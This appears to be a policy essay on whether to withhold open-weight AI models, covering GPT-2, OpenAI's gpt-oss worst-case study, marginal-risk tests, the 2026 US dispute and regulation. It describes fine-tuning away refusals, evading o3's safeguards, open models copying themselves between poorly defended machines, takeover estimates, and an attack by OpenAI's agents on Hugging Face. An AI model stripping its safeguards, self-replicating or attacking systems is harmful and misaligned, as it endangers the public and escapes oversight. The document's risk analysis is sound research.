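GLM-5.2 is easier to run. CAISI used a version that takes one byte per parameter, or about 750 gigabytes in total, which fits on a server with eight H200 chips. This version matched Z.ai's published scores on two tests. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers. At an illustrative $3 an hour per chip, renting eight chips costs about $17,500 a month. That is expensive for an individual, but an organised criminal group or a small company could pay it, and one server can run many agents at once.

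People with less money can use a smaller model, but they fall further behind. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. GPT-5, released the same week, scored 150. At 14 points a year, the gap is about eight months of progress. So a person with one such chip has to wait several months longer for a dangerous ability than someone who can rent a server.

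A cloud company that rents out a server knows who pays for it and can close the account, even if it never sees what the model writes. Pilz and colleagues suggest overseeing large computing clusters for a similar reason. But they mean clusters that train frontier models and run huge numbers of copies, and an order for eight chips looks like one from any ordinary business.

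## Whether a forecast can justify withholding a model

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI chose what it called a staged release, publishing a 124-million-parameter version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It used the nine months to watch for misuse and let outside researchers study the models, and in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

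By then the delay no longer protected anyone, because two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published a model of the same size in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

Critics said that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 for publicity and kept a useful model from researchers. Its defenders saw the decision as a chance to practice for more dangerous models while little was at stake. The episode can't settle the argument, because GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm however OpenAI released it. OpenAI was roughly right about the trend, since later language models could write convincing text in bulk, but it worried too much about GPT-2 itself.

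### What a trend can tell us about one model

The main objection to withholding a model because of a forecast is that a trend describes the best models of each period, not the one a developer is about to publish. If that model can't build an exploit, a forecast that another model will do so next year is a reason to worry about the other model. The developer should test its own model and base the release decision on the result.

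This would settle the question if tests were reliable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

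When a test can miss a dangerous ability, it matters how likely the ability was before the test. Suppose a test catches 70% of the models that have the ability and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't.

| Chance of the ability before the test | Chance after the model passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 25% |

A trend can help an evaluator estimate the probability in the first column. If most models of similar strength have the ability, a pass is much less reassuring than it would have been two years earlier. A better test reduces the influence of the forecast. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models, a pass would lower a 20% chance that a model is dangerous to 0.3%.

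Supporters of withholding also point out that release is permanent and that others can improve the model later. GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 show how large such improvements can be. A developer needs to forecast how much others could improve its model rather than rely on the frontier trend, because much of the frontier's growth comes from new and larger base models, while a downloaded model improves only through further training, better scaffolds and more inference compute.

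That forecast mainly has to cover the time until a better open model appears, because attackers will usually switch to the better one. In 2026, better open models appeared every few months. The permanence of a release matters most for the first open model to cross a danger threshold, because no earlier release has made the ability available.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with existing models central in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do with other technology. They called this addition the marginal risk and proposed six steps for assessing it:

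1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A language model can write a persuasive fraudulent email, but so can a criminal, and email services and web browsers already block many malicious links and attachments. The added risk may therefore be small even if the model writes very well. Kapoor and colleagues saw a clearer added risk in sexual images that people make of others without consent. When they applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that many hadn't compared open models with anything else.

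The US government reached a similar position that July. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether to restrict open weights. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that there is still no clear mechanism for moving from monitoring to restriction.

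The test is hard to apply because evaluators have to agree on what to compare the model with, and the right comparison depends on the attacker. A search engine may be the right comparison for a novice, while a state programme already employs specialists. Evaluators also need evidence about what models add for real users, and in biology that evidence consists largely of one laboratory trial with models from mid-2025.

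### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI used a form of this test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

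The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

| Area | Compared with OpenAI's closed o3 | Compared with open models |
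|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology, four tests by SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Hacking | Worse on every test that separated them | Not compared |

The extra training clearly improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The training made little difference to its hacking ability. No version completed any of the simulated networks without hints, and neither did o3. The model used its time poorly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches, and practice on security puzzles didn't fix these problems.

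Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but wouldn't advance the frontier. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models, if anything, overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because the team didn't give those models the same dangerous training. The comparison with o3 tended to understate it, because OpenAI can monitor o3 and ban its users, so publishing an equally capable model still increases the risk. Wallace and colleagues partly allowed for this by testing a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology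 requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece for Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured the model against "a moving target", using its own framework and no external oversight. The criticism about oversight is only partly fair. OpenAI made the final decision alone, but SecureBio ran some of the tests and METR gave feedback. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

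The hacking result looks less reassuring after GLM-5.3, which became much better at hacking through post-training alone, although its base model is about six times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues had warned that they might be underestimating the worst case, because they used a simple scaffold and limited training data that included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their study is good evidence of what a skilled team could add to gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but not of what better methods would add to the same weights a year later.

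Another of the study's results is discouraging for data filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the biological material in several of its pretraining datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues, who got much better results, removed the documents they flagged instead of halving their number.

### How risk can rise by small steps

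A developer that asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than existing ones can always find that it isn't. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and every developer may publish a model that beats the best open one by up to four points. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so after ten releases the best open model could score 80%, even though no single release was a large step.

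Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and said developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of releases pushes open models to a dangerous level. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued. One remedy is to require developers to measure each model against the open models of a particular date. The tenth release would then show a gain of 40 points.

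The marginal test is still reasonable for a developer acting alone. If an equally dangerous model is already on Hugging Face, withholding another one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of a possibly better product. But every developer can reason this way, so the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. A ceiling on absolute risk would prevent that only if it bound nearly all the developers capable of reaching it.

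### Expected deaths and the value of waiting

In 2025, one AI safety researcher estimated how many additional deaths would result from crossing such a ceiling. If open models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, the researcher expected about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models could. Most of those expected deaths came from a small chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, which the researcher took to have killed about 30 million people.

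The researcher thought that open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching the full estimate would require an increase of about 0.3 points or some allowance for even worse pandemics. As a rough check, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues raised their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 by about half a percentage point when they imagined AI making novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. But they counted outbreaks with as few as 100,000 deaths. A half-point increase would mean 500 expected deaths a year if an outbreak killed 100,000 people, and 150,000 if it killed 30 million. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how severe the outbreak would be, which nobody knows.

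At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researcher doubted that open release would bring economic benefits that large, but advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it. Open weights let outside researchers study how models work and how to control them, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The researcher put the chance of takeover at about 30% and expected AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average, or roughly 1.6 billion people. By those estimates, open models would offset one year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced the expected 1.6 billion deaths by one part in 16,000.

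Someone who thinks the larger danger is a thousand times smaller would need a reduction of one part in 16, which is much harder to believe. Open models may not reduce the danger at all, since they also help outsiders make AI more capable. The researcher acknowledged this, declined to advocate such releases, and said it would be an aggressive act for a company to decide on one by itself.

But the researcher expected open release to become harmful overall once models could speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5 or survive and spread without human help, and probably once they could speed up the development of new biological weapons. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that closed models may be near the first threshold, although additional chips and staff could explain part of the speedup. Open models can already copy themselves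 between poorly defended machines. Even on this fairly permissive view, the case for withholding models could soon become strong.

The number of lives saved by withholding a model depends on how soon a rival publishes an equal one. The same estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year comes to about 8,300 a month. If a developer withholds the first open model to cross the threshold and a rival publishes an equal one four months later, the delay prevents about 33,000 expected deaths. If an equal model is already public, withholding prevents almost none. A forecast of when rivals will catch up can therefore matter as much as a test of the model itself.

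### The dispute of July 2026

The question came up in Washington in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 startups told the government that a ban could weaken them and create a monopoly among the largest AI companies, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August.

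OpenAI and Google signed after the first 25 companies, but Anthropic didn't sign. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", although Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) notes that he didn't directly oppose a ban.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They add that many independent researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, while relying on a few closed models would leave the country with single points of failure.

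Their best example is Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help it investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. This was a real benefit, since there was little time to apply for special access. But it was one case, and closed developers could have prevented the problem by approving security teams in advance. Advance approval would help some defenders more than others. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who told Hall that providers offer special access for defensive research but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

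The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the signatories suggest. When volunteers fix a flaw in a program, users install the fix because they want it, but an attacker has no reason to install a new version of a model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably. Openness helps people discover such problems, but it doesn't help them correct the copies that attackers use.

The argument about power doesn't depend on any of this. If only a few companies may offer the most capable models, those companies decide who can use them, for what and at what price. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he questions letting so few control such systems and doubts that restricting American developers would keep similar models from malicious people elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restriction a greater threat to innovation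 and liberty than open models are to security. Its article makes a fair case about competition and choice but barely examines the security evidence, and it wrongly says that Claude attacked Hugging Face. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones.

Restrictions on open models could hurt many companies that already use them. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut, by its own figure, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. That saving doesn't depend on always having the most dangerous model available, so a rule that affected only a few frontier models would preserve most of it.

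Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position between the two sides in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because the people most likely to misuse them aren't legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that wide access generally favours defenders. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he feared that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years.

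Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents computing to the people who use them, and Anthropic sells a closed alternative. Their disagreement about defence is more useful to examine than their motives. Which side is right probably differs between software and biology, where defence is much slower.

### What would trigger a restriction

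The proposals of 2026 differ most in the evidence they would require before anyone had to act.

| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The open letter | Demonstrated harm | Protections tied to that harm |
| Amodei | High capability at present, in open and closed models | Mandatory safety tests before release |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Capability after others have modified the model | Full release, restricted release or suspension |
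| *Pacing the Frontier* | Forecast that AI will speed up its own development | International tools for slowing frontier development |

Waiting for demonstrated harm avoids restrictions based on mistaken fears, such as those about GPT-2. It works poorly for a rare catastrophe, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself, and by then people would already have the weights.

Amodei's rule would apply earlier. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models* reports that he wants the tests to cover hacking, biology and alignment. A regulator would first have to decide which models are capable enough to need testing, probably based on training compute or general benchmarks. It would also have to test modified versions of open models, since people can train away their refusals.

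In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.ai. Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may fully publish a green model if the risk stays acceptable even in harmful modified versions. The framework calls for staged release or access for approved users if a model is yellow, and suspension if it is red.

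The framework also considers who could use the model, where they would use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model might therefore be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable in two years, once laboratories screen DNA orders and companies have fixed their software, so developers and governments need to forecast whether defences will improve faster than open models do. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review whether small increases across many releases have added up.

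The framework is weakest in its yellow zone. The paper cites the delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but the delay lasted only two weeks. The model was then published in full, and its trained refusals were as easy to remove as before. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The evidence is thin, but open release clearly removes one obstacle to a model escaping control, since it doesn't have to steal weights that are already public.

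Özcan and colleagues proposed tiered release in *Beyond the Binary*. In their later article, they suggest that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This would preserve much of the value for research, but every approved user would have a copy to protect, and a single leak would make the weights public.

*Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to using a forecast as a trigger. It was published four days after the letter on open weights, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their concern was how fast developers build new models, and their central request doesn't address the weights of existing ones. None of the four proposals would withhold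 a model solely because a trend line predicts danger.

### Policy in the United States, Europe and China

In 2026, some US officials considered restrictions on Chinese models and others weighed mandatory safety tests for frontier models, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Backs AI Safety Tests Over Blanket Ban*. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* reports that a Senate proposal also raised fears that the government could shut down open models it considered a risk to public safety or the economy. The Energy Department, meanwhile, promotes open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative.

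Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The money would give developers a reason to make safeguards that are hard to remove. But nobody has yet built such safeguards for a frontier model, so the government might pay for performance alone.

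The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the European Commission can add others. This threshold relies on compute being a good guide to danger. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model would fall below the threshold even though it scores almost as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

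Someone who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the original training compute. The $4,400 of computing that removed GLM-5.3's refusals is far below that, and someone who did it for criminal purposes would be unlikely to report it.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has since called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations leave developers to decide whether to publish a model.

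Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so American or European limits on release would have little effect on the worldwide supply unless China adopted similar limits. Amodei says mandatory testing needs China's participation to be truly effective. Hedlin argues that agreement would be easier if American companies also published frontier open models, because both governments would then be restricting their own developers, and China would have less reason to see the proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.
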